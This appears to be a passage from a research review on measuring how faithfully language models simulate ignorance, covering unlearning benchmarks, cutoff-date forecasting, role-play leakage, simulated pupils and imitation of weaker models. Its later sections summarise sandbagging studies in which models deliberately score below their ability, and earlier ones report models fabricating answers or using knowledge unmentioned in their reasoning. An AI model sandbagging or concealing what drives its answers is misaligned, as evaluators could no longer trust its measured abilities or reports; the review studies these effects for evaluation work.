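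A model playing a virology novice who knows that vaccination eradicated smallpox should get the smallpox question right and miss the obscure ones. If it misses both, it is overacting. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a memory test that detects the same mistake in people. The examiner shows 50 drawings and then asks the patient to pick each one out from a pair. Guessing would give about 25, but a score below 45 on the second attempt raises suspicion, because people with real memory problems usually find the test easier than it looks. For language models, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the correlation between question difficulty and accuracy as a similar check.

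A novice in virology knows about smallpox. A model trained without any virology might have learned about it from history books, depending on which texts the developer left out. Whether failing a question about smallpox counts as a fault depends on whether the simulating model is supposed to imitate the novice or a model trained without those texts.

**How the wrong answers are distributed.** *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, using the entropy

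$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

where $c$ runs over the answer letters. With four options, $H$ is zero if one letter has all the probability and about 1.39 if all four are equally likely. Equal probabilities might seem the natural sign of ignorance, but people who don't know the capital of Australia tend to say Sydney. A model that gave Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth 25% each would be a poor imitation of them. On a test full of such questions, honest ignorance would score below 25, so a below-chance score is good evidence of inverted knowledge only if the wrong options are no more tempting than the right one. A simulation can also produce patterns that have nothing to do with the subject, as when one small model that Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told to underperform gave 58% of its answers as E or F out of ten letters.

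**Related facts and inferences.** A model may fail to name Harry Potter's school and yet say that the school is in Scotland. It needs the name to work out the location, so it has not forgotten the name. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that supposedly forgotten facts were often easier to recover with questions that require several steps of inference than with direct questions. But some inferences need no forgotten knowledge, and a faithful simulation should still make them. For example, anyone who reads the name "Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry" can guess that the pupils study magic. A test of this criterion therefore has to include both inferences that should fail and inferences that should succeed.

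If a model says "I don't know" to one wording of a question but answers another correctly, the knowledge is still there. The scoring method can also change the result. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning an unlearned model restored its original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but comparable fine-tuning did not restore it when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts.

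Someone who is only guessing may well choose B the first time and D the next, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time could simulate ignorance less faithfully than one whose answers vary. How much the model appears to know, measured over many questions, should stay the same even if individual answers change.

### A reference model that never saw the data

The most direct way to apply these criteria is to compare the simulation with a model that really is ignorant. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) set up a case where such a model is easy to make. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000. Since the authors do not exist, the models could have learned about them only from this data. To make the ignorant model, they fine-tuned the original model again without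 the forget set, which covered 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

They compare the two models by a truth ratio, computed for each question $q$ in the forget set:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(a_i \mid q)^{1/|a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, the $a_i$ are five wrong answers in the same form, and the exponents correct for length in tokens. A model that knows the fact gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, which makes $R$ small. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have made the original wording unusually likely.

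The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios. For any value of $R$, one can ask what share of a model's truth ratios lie below it, and the test finds the value at which the two models' shares differ most. This largest difference is $D$. The benchmark's measure of forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

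$$p \approx 2\exp(-N D^2)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions in the forget set. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally means that the test can tell the models apart. Two sets of truth ratios from models trained with and without the forgotten authors gave $p \approx 2 \times 10^{-19}$.

None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried came close to working, including one that trained the model to reply with variants of "I do not know the answer". When the forget set contained only two authors, no method reached a p-value of 0.05. With more authors to forget, some models reached high p-values but were no longer usable. A prompted teacher might do no better, since Thaker and colleagues found that a one-line instruction left the answers unchanged on the same benchmark, TOFU.

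The test can detect inverted knowledge, because truth ratios that are too high also increase $D$. But it cannot check which questions the model misses. Swapping a model's truth ratios for an easy question and an obscure one would not change $D$.

A high p-value can also result from too little data. A difference of about 0.10 is enough to push $p$ below 0.05 with 400 questions, but with 40 questions the difference has to be about 0.30. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) treats a higher p-value as a sign of more complete forgetting, which can overstate the forgetting when the forget set is small.

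For a broad subject such as virology, this reference model is rarely available, because the developer would have to repeat pretraining without any of the relevant text. The developer would also have to decide what the model should still know, and the right choice is unclear. Virology overlaps with immunology, the history of vaccines and news about epidemics, and each way of drawing the boundary would produce a different ignorant model. Maini and colleagues similarly ask what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star, since such people appear in so many documents.

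### Admitting a gap or inventing an answer

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, judge unlearned models by their honesty. They want a model to admit that it lacks the forgotten knowledge and to keep admitting it when asked again. They count a model as dishonest if it invents an answer, or if it refuses at first and then answers.

To measure this, they asked open-ended versions of about 1,200 WMDP biology questions and used a keyword search to find refusals such as "I don't know". After each refusal, they asked the model, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" A "yes" or another refusal counted as consistent. The table shows the percentage of all questions that Zephyr-7B refused at first and the percentage that it refused consistently.

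| Version of Zephyr-7B | Refused at first | Held to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then fine-tuning on refusals | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, trains the model's internal activations on the forget set to resemble those it has when declining unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular man has. ReVa did better on the follow-up question than fine-tuning on refusals did, but its refusal rate fell from 64.0% to 25.5% over five rounds of follow-ups.

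RMU lowers the multiple-choice score to near chance, but the RMU model almost never answers that it doesn't know, so many of its answers must be made up. In one example, it gave a fabricated description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks. The refusal rate doesn't directly measure how often the model makes up answers, because right answers, wrong answers and gibberish all count as non-refusals. The follow-up question also has a weakness, because a model that answers "yes" to everything would appear perfectly consistent.

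Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" to the multiple-choice questions as a fifth option, E. To check whether models chose it for its meaning, they replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. After an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the original answers, Llama-3-8B chose E 71.0% of the time when option E was "I don't know" and 71.1% when it was the weather sentence, so its apparent admissions of ignorance were just a preference for the letter E. Fine-tuning the same model on refusals without first removing the knowledge raised its refusal rate on open questions from 5.9% to 15.0%, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%.

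A teacher that often says "I don't know" may be more honest than a truly ignorant model, and therefore imitate one less accurately. The original Zephyr-7B missed about 35% of the multiple-choice questions but refused only 1.9% of the open ones, so when it doesn't know an answer, it usually makes one up. A version trained without any virology would presumably do the same.

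## How much models use what they are told not to know

Language models don't know what happened after their training text ends, so forecasting is a convenient way to compare simulated ignorance with real ignorance. Some researchers test forecasting without waiting for new events by asking questions whose answers are already known and telling the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. If a model can do this, it should forecast events it has read about no better than events it cannot have read about.

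### An instruction to forget everything after 2022

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on nine models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. They used 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of them came before the earliest model cutoff, the date at which a model's training text reportedly ends, so every model had probably read those answers. The answers to the other 276 came after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models had to simulate ignorance of the outcomes in the first group, but were really ignorant of those in the second.

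A forecast is a probability $p$ that the answer is yes. The Brier score measures its error:

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Lower is better. Leakage shows up as a gap between the two sets of questions:

$$\Delta = \bar{B}_{\text{later}} - \bar{B}_{\text{earlier}}$$

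If the models simulated ignorance perfectly and the questions were equally hard, $\Delta$ would be about zero.

Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. One of the paper's tables gives 0.11 as the score with the instruction, but this doesn't fit the other results. Li and colleagues report remaining gaps that average about 0.07 over the nine models, which would put the instructed models near 0.17 on the earlier questions.

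The instruction worked far better on some subjects than on others. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because so much text describes them. If so, a model should be better at simulating ignorance of an obscure laboratory method than of Harry Potter. The evidence for this is weak, since each of the six subject areas has only about 80 questions, assuming an even split.

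Three of the nine models are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Their remaining gap was 0.086, against 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt asked all the models to reason step by step, the gaps were slightly larger, at 0.097 and 0.067. GPT-4o checked the written reasoning for references to anything after the cutoff and found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2% of the others'. Human readers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. Apparently a model can use later knowledge to improve a forecast without mentioning that knowledge in its written reasoning.

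It is hard to tell from a single forecast whether a model used what it was told not to know. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the historical rate was around 10–20% and then forecast 4%. A well-read person in 2022 might have given the same forecast. The leak was more obvious when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability to a new country joining NATO in 2023 and cited the votes of the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. The evidence for hidden leakage comes from averages over hundreds of questions, so the two sets of questions being compared have to be comparable.

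### Whether the later questions were harder

Human forecasters don't seem to have found 2025 harder to predict than 2023, which could also have produced a gap. Metaculus users' predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. This difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the models' remaining gap.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text reportedly covers that quarter, while GPT-5.1's ends in September. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, where lower is better. A forecaster who always gives one answer the probability $q$ and is right exactly that often has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, so these scores correspond to being right about 84% and 71% of the time. General skill doesn't explain the difference, because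 DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21) on questions that neither model could have seen.

Both models faced the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the difference between them. But one pair of models can't show how large the leakage is. The models come from different companies and differ in training text and method as well as cutoff, though Li and colleagues call the cutoff the only variable. Li and colleagues also don't give the number of questions or a margin of error for the comparison. If there were 30 questions, a single one on which DeepSeek-V3.2 was confidently right and GPT-5.1 confidently wrong would account for about 0.03, nearly half the difference. The cutoffs are also uncertain. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2's as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another, and *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting by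 language models, treats a cutoff date as only a coarse proxy for what a model's weights contain.

Following each of the two models over time gives better evidence. GPT-5.1's error jumps by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 after January 2025. If the world had become harder to predict, both should have got worse at the same time.

Some of the supposedly unseen questions may have involved events covered in the model's training data. One of the paper's examples of true ignorance is a question about whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated cutoff is January 2025, and its reasoning cites a report of 25 November 2024. Unless the question included that report, the model was using forbidden knowledge here as well. Questions like this would make the measured gap too small.

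The later questions also don't show what a model from 2022 would predict. The models' training text doesn't include the outcomes, but it covers 2023 and much of 2024, which the models are told to ignore. A cleaner experiment would compare two models trained in the same way on text up to different dates, with the later one told to ignore the extra years. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes suitable models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens for a different cutoff. Models trained on later text predicted financial returns better. For the instruction-following version, the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. If telling the model to ignore the later text removed that advantage, it would be good evidence that the model can simulate ignorance.

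### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Forecasts show that something leaks, but they don't show which kinds of knowledge a model can set aside. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested three kinds on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o by instructing them to adopt an earlier cutoff:

| What the model should set aside | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
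| A fact that the question asks for | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A new word or meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that the question doesn't mention | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because in 2018 nobody knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The model has to notice that the pandemic affects the answer and then reason as if it had not happened. The models usually failed to do this.

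Even the higher success rates may overstate how well the models simulate ignorance. The questions about facts and unmentioned events had two options, one for each cutoff, and a model passed if the instruction made it switch. A model that knew the Games took place in 2021 and deliberately avoided that answer would also pass, so the test cannot distinguish this from ignorance. For word meanings, a definition passed if it moved at all towards the old meaning relative to the new one, which a random change of wording would do about half the time.

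Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on these results by having the model write something before it answers. In Self-Recall, the model states its cutoff in one short sentence. In Question-Recall, it recalls relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their dates. They counted an answer as correct only if it would have been right at the cutoff. On the questions about unmentioned events, Self-Recall followed by Question-Recall raised GPT-4o from 50.5% to 66.4%, Llama-3.3-70B from 39.0% to 58.6% and gpt-oss-120b from 61.6% to 70.2%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score, to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suggest that such reasoning brings up the facts the model is supposed to ignore.

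GPT-4o's starting point was much higher here than in the original test. By the original measure, which counts any switch, the same instruction worked 56.7% of the time for Asai and colleagues and 14.4% for Gao and colleagues. Asai and colleagues had kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which removes cases where a model has no correct present-day answer to switch from. The success rate on this test therefore depends a good deal on the choice of questions.

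They also built a new test that asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. The model denied the event 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% of the time with the two recall steps together. But with a cutoff in place the right answer was always no, so a model that denied everything would score 100%. A fairer test would include events from before the cutoff, which the model should still confirm.

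### Characters who should know less

The same problem arises in role-play, where dates aren't involved. Zhang (2026) wrote 480 short scenes for *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, each containing a fact the character cannot know. In one group, someone reveals where an object is, but the character doesn't speak the language or can't hear the speech. The model playing the character receives the whole scene, including the fact and a note about what the character can perceive. A companion then asks, for instance, what the speaker said.

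Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In one version the glove is in the church, and in the other the broom is in the stairwell. A reply uses the hidden fact if it names the object or place from its own version. It might do so by luck, so Zhang subtracts the rate at which replies name the object or place from the twin:

$$D = I(\text{own version's fact}) - I(\text{twin's fact})$$

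Here $I$ is 1 if the reply includes at least part of the fact and 0 otherwise. Lucky guesses are equally common in both versions, so they cancel out on average.

Zhang tested 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters each. Their average $D$ was 66.7 percentage points when the character didn't speak the language and 72.2 points when the character couldn't hear. Misunderstanding the scene explains little of this. When asked separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and leakage was still 68.4 points in the scenes the models had understood correctly. One reply contradicted itself by saying, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then mentioning the parking lot.

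The hidden facts also affected what characters did. Four of the models had to choose between two places to search. They chose a place 49 to 63 percentage points more often when the hidden fact pointed to it than when the fact pointed to the other place.

Most of the proprietary models did far better. The table shows their leakage in percentage points when the companion asks directly what the speaker said. The last column gives leakage for a plainer prompt about unheard speech, before and after Zhang replaced its instructions, character description, scene layout and question with those used in the other columns.

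| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Plainer prompt, before → after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 → 67.2 |
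| Average of the 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 | 64 → 97 |

All six proprietary models reported the speech about 99% of the time when the character could understand it, so they were not just leaving speech out across the board. But good behaviour in one format doesn't guarantee it in another. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, so a developer who checks a novice prompt in a single format could easily be misled.

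Removing the hidden fact from the prompt and leaving only what the character could observe worked best. For the open-weight models, this reduced leakage across four kinds of hidden information from 60.7 points to zero. There is no equally simple remedy when the knowledge is in the model's weights.

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) had models play 40 real and fictional characters and asked them about things outside each character's time or world. A model had to say whether the character knew of the thing and, in a separate run, answer a multiple-choice question about it. The right choice was always to decline. GPT-5.5 recognised that the character wouldn't know but chose an answer anyway in 50.3% of cases, compared with 33.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.1% for GPT-4o.

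Lucky guesses explain few of GPT-5.5's correct answers. In 519 cases, it recognised that a character wouldn't know another figure, yet correctly answered a question about that figure. In 510 of these, it could also supply a fact about the figure when it played that figure instead. Still, the test counts an honest guess as a failure, so it measures willingness to decline as well as leakage.

### Knowledge that shows only in a rating

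A model can also deny knowing anything about an item and still be influenced by what it knows. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, measured this in simulated surveys, which companies run with language models in place of human respondents. They paired obscure real products, substances and organisations with similar-looking invented names. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a food supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They told the model to play a person who knew little about the field and had never heard of the item, and then to rate the item from 1 to 7.

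Psyllyer humb is an invented name that nobody knows anything about, so its rating is a baseline for ignorance. The researchers discarded 697 of 1,158 invented names because at least one of the tested models claimed to recognise them, which also shows that such claims are unreliable.

In a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 96 questions to each model, the simulated person never claimed to know a real item. However, the models' knowledge still affected their ratings. Real items with a good record got 0.324 points more than their invented twins, with a 95% interval from 0.243 to 0.407. All five models showed the effect, from 0.188 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.407 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The effect was small compared with the gap when the model played an expert and could use its knowledge, where items with a good record scored at least 2.8 points above items with a bad one.

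It might reflect knowledge of the item's record or just a feeling that the name is real. Lee and colleagues separate these by also using items with a bad record. If $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the differences between real items and their twins for good and bad records, then

$$F = \frac{d_+ + d_-}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{d_+ - d_-}{2}$$

$F$ is the part that raises both kinds of item, as familiarity would, and $S$ is the part that depends on the record. The split assumes that familiarity helps both kinds equally and that good and bad records have equal and opposite effects. For household chemicals, where the question was about safety, $d_+$ was 0.285 and $d_-$ was −0.565, so $F = -0.140$ and $S = 0.425$. The model rated hazardous chemicals as less safe than invented ones, although it was supposed to know nothing about either. For brands, where the question was about buying, $d_+$ was 0.505 and $d_-$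 was 0.631, so $F = 0.568$ and $S = -0.063$. Companies with a bad record benefited as much as those with a good one.

The names alone could explain the brand result, since a real company's name may sound more like a company. The chemicals result is harder to explain this way, though a name can also hint at a hazard. Even without a role to play, the models scored invented names modelled on good items 0.791 points higher than those modelled on bad ones. There is also no human comparison, and a person who had never heard of psyllium husk might well prefer it to Psyllyer humb. Averaging over subjects would have hidden much of this, because the difference across all items with a bad record was only 0.077, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

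### Pupils who are too clever

Simulated pupils have to lack skills as well as facts. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied conversations in which teachers practised on pupils played by GPT-4o or GPT-5.3-chat. One pupil, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74. When asked how many of 325 apples remain after someone takes 30, he should answer 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. On another occasion it explained exactly what Raphael's mistake was, which Raphael cannot know.

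Xu and colleagues took 130 conversations that each contained at least one such lapse, usually one that made the pupil too competent, and put the questions that had caused the lapses to five model configurations again. With GPT-5.3-chat and the subtraction lesson, the pupil lapsed again 61.7% of the time when the question came alone, 88.3% when the original conversation came first, and 70.0% when the model rewrote the pupil's side of that conversation. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused lapses. The original conversations are also the ones in which GPT-5.3-chat had lapsed. But four of the five configurations lapsed least often on isolated questions in both lessons tested, so short tests probably overstate how well models simulate ignorance.

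Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked six models to answer questions about a text as a typical Norwegian child of 10 or 11 would. Real pupils got 68.7% right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. GPT-5.4 simulated the pupils less faithfully than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash less faithfully than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports a similar result in algebra, where seven baseline methods with three models all left simulated pupils within 14 percentage points of the maximum, however weak the pupils were supposed to be.

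The way the question is asked may explain part of the reading result. If 69% of children answer a question correctly, the typical child's answer is the correct one. A model that gave the typical answer to every such question would score 100%, even if it could predict exactly how often children fail. It could still assign the correct answer a probability of 69%, and an unlearning method that trains on probabilities could use this.

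### Whether stronger models leak less

The evidence on stronger models seems contradictory. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 hardly leaked in Zhang's scenes, and Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally had fewer lapses. But the reasoning models in the forecasting study leaked more than the others, and the strongest models were the least convincing at simulating children in Balog and Bakken's reading tests.

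Much of the conflict may come from differences in what the tests count. Zhang counts a leak only when the reply names the hidden fact, while forecasts and ratings also capture influence that the model never states. A model could therefore get much better at not mentioning a fact and still let it affect its judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never claimed to know a real product, yet it rated the good ones 0.289 points above their twins.

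Reasoning models also did well on the questions about unmentioned events. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 switched their answers 47.8% to 72.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did so 12.5% to 20.1% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 was one of the reasoning models with the larger average gap in forecasting. Perhaps reasoning helps a model work out how an ignorant person would answer a question about the Olympics that has a definite answer, but doesn't help it choose an uninformed probability for an election whose winner it knows.

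The forecasting result is weak evidence against reasoning, though. It compares three models with six others, and the difference between 0.086 and 0.064 comes without a margin of error. The grouping is also doubtful, because Li and colleagues put gpt-oss among the models without reasoning training, but Zhang ran the smaller gpt-oss at high reasoning effort.

Experiments that change only the amount of reasoning give mixed results. More reasoning effort lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's leakage from 26.0 to 3.0 points in the scenes with an unknown language. Switching on reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-27B's leakage from 73 to 18 points for unheard speech, but raised GLM-4.7-Flash's from 63 to 89 in the language scenes. As a simulated pupil, GPT-5.5 at high effort had slightly fewer lapses on isolated questions and slightly more in conversation.

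Of these experiments, only Zhang's include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and they put the hidden fact in the prompt. The newest models tested on knowledge in their weights are GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, and that knowledge leaked into both models' survey ratings. The newest models in the forecasting study are GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It is therefore unclear whether the best current models can keep what they learned in training out of a forecast.

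### A teacher that reads instead of writing

In all these experiments the model writes an answer, but a prompted teacher usually scores a passage it didn't write. Applying the results to the teacher or its student is therefore an inference.

The teacher can't decline to answer. In the middle of a sentence in a virology paper, "I've never heard of it" is hardly a plausible continuation, so the probability has to go to other words. Forecasts and ratings are the closest match because they also force a judgement, and in both, models used what they were told not to know. This suggests the teacher will tend to favour the right technical term slightly more than a truly ignorant model would. We can't infer how much more, because 0.3 points on a rating scale can't be converted into a probability for a word.

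Most of the improvements from recall and reasoning depend on the model writing something first, which a teacher that only scores a given text doesn't do. A developer could imitate Self-Recall by putting a fixed statement of ignorance at the start of the prompt, but Question-Recall would need a new text for each passage. The written-answer tests are more directly relevant to DUET, whose student learns from the teacher's replies to questions.

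An expert's passage will also tend to make the teacher break its role, as the calculation for ELM's prefixes suggested. Xu and colleagues' pupil likewise lapsed more often after the original conversation than after one the model had partly rewritten. Dropping the role-play probably wouldn't help. When Zhang asked the open-weight models to write the character's line as the author of the scene, which is closer to continuing a document, leakage was only 6 points lower than in role-play.

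However, Zhang's figures would overstate the problem if applied to a forget-set passage. If a paper names a virus in its first sentence, a truly ignorant model can repeat the name in the second. Leakage here means using knowledge from the weights, so using a fact the passage has already stated doesn't count.

One advantage of a teacher that works with probabilities is that a developer can correct them. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) do this for stock-market predictions. They search for a prompt that brings out the model's memory of past prices, then lower the probability of the words that prompt favours, rather than asking the model to forget. In the model that changed most, this cut the average simulated trading return over the memorised period by 67.1%. Returns in 2025, outside that period, changed little for the three largest of the five models. ELM's expert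 prefix works on a similar principle.

Tests of written answers can miss the errors that matter most for training. Suppose a teacher gives the right term a probability of 5% where a truly ignorant model would give it 1%. The most likely word is wrong in both cases, so a test of only the teacher's top answer would miss the leak. A student trained to match the full distribution would still learn the 5%. Detecting the difference would require running a truly ignorant model on the same passages and comparing the probabilities word by word. Models trained on data up to different cutoff dates, like those in *DatedGPT*, would make this possible for news events, but not for a subject such as virology.

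## How well a strong model imitates a weaker one

Imitating a weaker model is a useful stand-in for simulating ignorance because the weaker model is usually available for comparison. Both models can take the same test, and comparing their answers one by one shows whether they miss the same questions and give the same wrong answers. A version of the strong model that never learned, say, virology is rarely available for this kind of check. Much of the evidence comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

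### The same score from different answers

Suppose a weak model answers 50 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and a strong model could answer all 100. The strong model can bring its own score down to 50 in several ways:

| What the strong model does | Score | Right on the same questions as the weak model | Same answer as the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 50 | 50 | 100 |
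| Copies the successes and picks wrong answers at random | 50 | 50 | About 67 |
| Throws away half of its right answers at random | 50 | About 25 | About 33 |

In the last row, the strong model keeps 50 right answers, and the weak model also gets about half of those questions right. The two models miss about 25 of the same questions, and on a third of those they happen to choose the same wrong option.

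Two unrelated models with these scores would thus give the same answer 33 times out of 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for such coincidences:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each model kept its score but their answers were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If answers are compared only as right or wrong, the model that throws answers away at random agrees with the weak model on 25 successes and 25 failures, so $p_o = 0.5$. Chance agreement is also $p_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, so $\kappa = 0$. The other two imitators get $\kappa = 1$. If agreement means choosing the same option, and all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, $p_e$ is 0.33 and the model that copies only the successes gets $(0.67 - 0.33)/(1 - 0.33) = 0.5$.

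A kappa slightly above zero is weak evidence of imitation. Suppose the strong model could answer only 90 of the 100 questions, including the 50 the weak model gets right, and gave wrong answers to 40 of those 90 at random. It would share about 28 correct answers with the weak model and get $\kappa = 0.11$. The models would agree more than chance predicts only because ten questions were too hard for both. A kappa of 1 is too much to expect, since even two weak models trained in the same way from different random starting points would disagree on some questions. The kappa between two such models is a fairer target.

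Unlearning that removes a random half of a student model's virology knowledge may reach the intended score, but it leaves half of the dangerous facts in place and removes half of the harmless ones.

### Asking for a particular score

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024) contains the first formal definition of sandbagging, according to *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). Van der Weij and colleagues showed that a developer could prompt or fine-tune a model to do badly on chosen tests while it kept its general abilities, and that models could aim for a score the user specified. Tice and colleagues confirmed that models could aim for a score by testing Llama-3-8B on school science questions. When they told it to answer at most $x$% of the questions correctly, its accuracy followed $x$ up to its normal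 level of about 75%.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to drawing alarming conclusions from such experiments. They compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers often failed to rule out ordinary explanations. In the experiment they discuss, van der Weij and colleagues told a model either to answer correctly or to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model did worse under the second instruction, which may show only that models tend to follow instructions.

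This objection is fair when the results are used as evidence that models hide their abilities of their own accord. But a developer who prompts a teacher model to act ignorant needs to know how well it can follow that instruction, which is what these experiments test.

Newer models imitate weaker ones badly, at least when the instruction names a score. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, told models to answer four-option reasoning questions at a given fraction of their normal ability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

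| Requested share of normal score | Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 90.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| 80% | About 90 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| 60% | About 90 | 98.0 | 91.6 |
| 40% | 89.6 | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| 20% (30% for Gemini) | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Qwen3.5-4B ignored the request. Claude Opus 5 also ignored it at 60%, where it should have scored about 58, but overshot at 40%, where it should have scored about 39. At 20%, it clearly inverted its knowledge, getting almost everything wrong.

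The jump makes sense if the models answer each question separately, because they then can't keep count of their right answers. To score 60%, a model must either choose at random whether to answer correctly or judge whether a weaker model would know each answer. If it applies one rule to every question, such as "the user wants mistakes", its score will jump from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Llama-3-8B may have seemed better at this partly because Tice and colleagues asked for "maximally x%", which any lower score satisfies.

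These failures might not carry over to a teacher prompted to answer as a novice, because that prompt doesn't include a score. But the teacher would still have to make the same judgement about each question, and none of the three models showed much sign of doing so.

### A preference for certain letters

Cacioli tested instructions closer to a novice prompt, on 2,000 ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. He told three small models to underperform and to behave like a much weaker model. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini gave the same answer with and without the instructions on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B changed far more and lost 35% to 70% of its right answers, but largely by favouring the letters E and F.

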